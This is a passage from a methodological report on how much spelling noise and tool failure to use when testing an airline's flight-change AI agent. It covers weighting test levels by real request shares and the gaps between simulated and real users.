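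Text messages between students are a doubtful model for requests to an agent. Non-standard spelling includes deliberate shortenings such as "u" for "you" as well as typos, and a customer who wants the right flight has more reason to be clear than a student writing to a friend. Ryu and colleagues apply the 30% level to both typos and shortenings, and acknowledge that they didn't match the frequency of each to real text. They also cite a count in which about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a dictionary, but the share in edited English was 17%, only about eight percentage points lower. The 30% level is easier to defend for the social media posts that their judges are meant to read than for requests to an agent.

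Some studies have counted errors in text that people wrote for language models. *WaLLM* (2025) examined questions to a chatbot on WhatsApp, and *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) examined students' questions to course assistants. *PromptSet* (2024) looked at prompts that developers had written into their programs. All three report the share of messages that contain an error, whereas the 30% and 50% levels are shares of words. To compare them, suppose that a message has 18 words, like the flight request, and that each word has the same independent chance r of an error. Then

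share of messages with an error = 1 − (1 − r)¹⁸.

| Text or test level | Messages with an error | Words with an error |
|---|---|---|
| *WaLLM*, spelling | **9%** | 0.5% |
| *PromptSet*, typing errors | **about 12.5%** | 0.7% |
| Course assistants, grammar | **15.5%** | 0.9% |
| Level at which accuracy began to fall for Hu and colleagues | 90% | **12%** |
| Ryu and colleagues, "authentic" level | 99.8% | **30%** |
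| David and colleagues, stress test | over 99.9% | **50%** |

The published figures are in bold, and the formula gives the others. At the 30% level, practically every flight request would contain an error, while in the counts from real use, at most about one message in six did. The conversion is rough, but neither of two corrections would bring the real rate per word close to 30%. If the WhatsApp questions averaged only five words, errors in 9% of the questions would correspond to errors in about 1.9% of words. Errors also tend to cluster in some people's messages, which raises the rate per word for the same share of messages.

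*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher measurement. A grammar checker found an average of 9.17 errors in the user messages from 1,000 real chatbot conversations, but the paper doesn't give the unit. Users wrote about 150 words per conversation, so the figure amounts to about 6 errors per hundred words if it is a count per conversation, or about 9 if it is a percentage. The rate of typing errors is probably lower, because grammar checkers flag more than misspellings. An average of that size would still leave some users above 12%.

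None of these samples represents airline customers. *WaLLM* had 96 users, and 6% of them wrote 80% of the questions. Most of the errors reported in *PromptSet* are extrapolated from 200 that two people checked by hand. Old chats between customers and an airline's human staff would be too tidy to use instead. Zhang and Yu found that customers' grammar scored 5.3% higher, and their politeness 14.5% higher, when they wrote to a human agent than when they wrote to a chatbot, although a language model did the scoring. The two sets of messages were about equally clear and informative. The best available estimate for requests to an agent is therefore a few errors per hundred words at most, with a minority of users far above that. A tester who needs a better estimate has to count the errors in real requests.

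### Setting a budget for the flight-change agent

The airline can set a budget for the typed request in five steps. The counts are invented.

1. **Choose the target.** The airline starts with the request, because it has no control over how customers write.
2. **Measure the variation.** It draws 400 customers at random and takes each one's first message to the agent about a flight change. Drawing customers, not messages, stops a few frequent users from dominating the sample. Two people count the misspelled words. They find none in 280 requests, one or two in 100, and three or more in 20.
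3. **Set a typical level and a high percentile.** Most requests have no errors, so the typical level is correct spelling. The middle request among the 100 has one misspelled word. The middle of the worst 20, which is the 97.5th percentile of all requests, has four. The airline tests zero, one and four misspelled words and makes four its budget. In an 18-word request, one word is 6% and four are 22%. It copies the kinds of error from the logged requests, including abbreviations and any corrections that phones got wrong.
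4. **Check validity.** Readers who haven't seen the original say which booking, date, seat and price limit each altered request asks for. Numbers need a separate test. If a customer types "15 May" instead of "14 May", the agent can't know, and booking the 15th is correct. If the customer types "7QK3", the lookup fails and the agent can ask.
5. **Test beyond the budget.** The airline also runs requests with nine misspelled words, half of the total. It reports this result separately as a stress test, and leaves it out of the estimate of everyday success.

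The stress test shows how many more errors the agent can tolerate if customers' habits change. An agent that scores nearly the same with nine errors as with four can handle a large increase, while one whose score drops sharply at five is close to its limit.

The same steps work for the other targets, with different records.

| Target | Where to measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and procedures | Past versions of the airline policy | Rules added, moved or reworded per revision |
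| Carried-over context | Stored conversations | Tokens of unrelated chat before the request |
| Tool descriptions | Suppliers' notices of changes | Fields renamed or removed per year |
| Tool results | Server logs | Failed calls per hundred, after automatic retries |

A yearly average is misleading for tool failures because they come in bursts. Suppose 0.2% of calls fail in 99 out of every 100 hours, and 20% fail in the remaining hour. If traffic is equal in every hour, the average is about 0.4%, which matches neither condition. The airline should test at 0.2% as the typical failure rate and 20% as the high one.

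A new service has no logs from which to estimate perturbation rates, so its developers can use rates from a similar service, run a small pilot, and show how the expected success would change if the rates from the similar service were wrong.

### Why levels need weights

Suppose the agent's success rates at the three levels are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. Each level stands for a known share of requests.

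| Misspelled words | Share of requests | Success | Share × success | Share × failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| One or two | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Three or more | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The expected success is 0.85. The plain average of the three success rates is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40)/3 = 0.70, which would be correct only if a third of customers wrote as badly as the worst 5%. Adding more severe levels would lower the plain average further, even if the customers and the agent stayed the same.

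Weights can also change which agent looks better. A second agent with success rates of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.70 has a plain average of 0.79, well above the first agent's 0.70. But its expected success is 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.83, slightly below the first agent's 0.85.

The weights are also estimates. With 20 of 400 requests at the worst level, the 95% interval for that level's share is about 3% to 8%. If the true share were 8% and 67% of requests had no errors, the expected success rate would be about 0.84. A modest mistake in the weights therefore matters much less here than using no weights. The airline should still publish the success rate at each level so that a company whose customers write differently can apply its own weights.

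### What measured rates leave out

Logs may underrepresent the people who struggled most, because some may give up before the system stores a request. If half of the customers who write with many errors leave this early, the worst level's true share is about 9.5% (0.10/1.05) rather than 5%, and expected success falls from 0.85 to 0.83. A lack of complaints doesn't show success either, since the users of *WaLLM* left nearly two thirds of its unacceptable answers unchallenged. An airline can reduce the bias in its logs by including abandoned chats and sampling each customer's first message, before the customer has learned to rephrase. It would still miss people who never tried the agent.

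A harder problem is that language models write much of the noise in agent tests, and their noise differs from people's. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, people averaged 9.17 errors, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3, playing the user, averaged 2 to 3. GPT-5.2 came much closer, with 9.91 or 6.52 depending on its instructions, but it wrote 659 or 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for people. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and disclosed more about themselves than people did. In the chats studied in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people made about twice as many spelling errors as the language models.

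These differences carry over to agent benchmarks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were more alike, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. Agents don't always score higher with simulated customers, although these differences should make tasks easier. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted τ-bench's retail tasks. Compared with these people, simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

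Training a simulator on real messages helps. UserLM, a model trained to write like chatbot users, came closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, with 10.77 errors and 90 words. It had an advantage, because some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on. Where privacy rules allow, an airline can use real opening messages instead of simulated ones, with the names and booking details replaced. Later turns still need a simulator or a person because they depend on what the agent did.

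Perturbations also occur together. A customer in a hurry misspells words, drops punctuation and abbreviates in the same message. Ryu and colleagues measured how often such a combination changed a judge's verdict at their 30% level. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 4.3% for lost punctuation, 10.6% for informal spelling, 10.7% for typing errors and 12.3% for all three at once. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the same order were 1.7%, 1.9%, 1.7% and 2.1%. Tests of one kind of noise therefore understate the effect of the mixture, as Ryu and colleagues conclude, but adding up the separate effects would overstate it far more. Part of the increase occurred because the combination changed more of the text, altering 47% of the tokens, while typing errors alone altered less than 30%.

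Combinations across targets may matter more, and their frequency is easy to misjudge. Suppose 5% of requests have many misspellings and 5% arrive while the flight search is failing. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.25% of requests. But a storm that cancels flights could both overload the search tool and send hurried customers to their phones, and the two could then coincide in as many as 5%. The airline can't calculate this overlap from the separate rates, but it can estimate it by sampling whole sessions from its logs, so that each request keeps its own chat history and tool failures.

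Finally, rare inputs can matter more than common ones. In the worked example, the worst-spelled 5% of requests account for 0.03 of the 0.15 failures, or a fifth. Suppose that when the agent fails on one of the other requests, it usually hands the customer to staff, but when it fails on one of these, it usually makes a wrong booking, which costs ten times as much. If a handoff costs one unit, the cost per request is 0.07 + 0.05 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.42 units, and the worst-spelled 5% account for 0.30 of it, or 71%. An airline deciding whether to let the agent make bookings unsupervised needs this calculation more than the average success rate.

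Some dangerous conditions will not appear in the sample. If none of 400 randomly sampled requests shows a particular problem, the exact binomial method gives only 95% confidence that the problem affects less than about 0.75% of requests. With 200,000 requests a year, that could still mean up to about 1,500 cases. The airline therefore has to construct such cases deliberately, test them separately, and decide how often the agent may fail based on how serious one failure would be.
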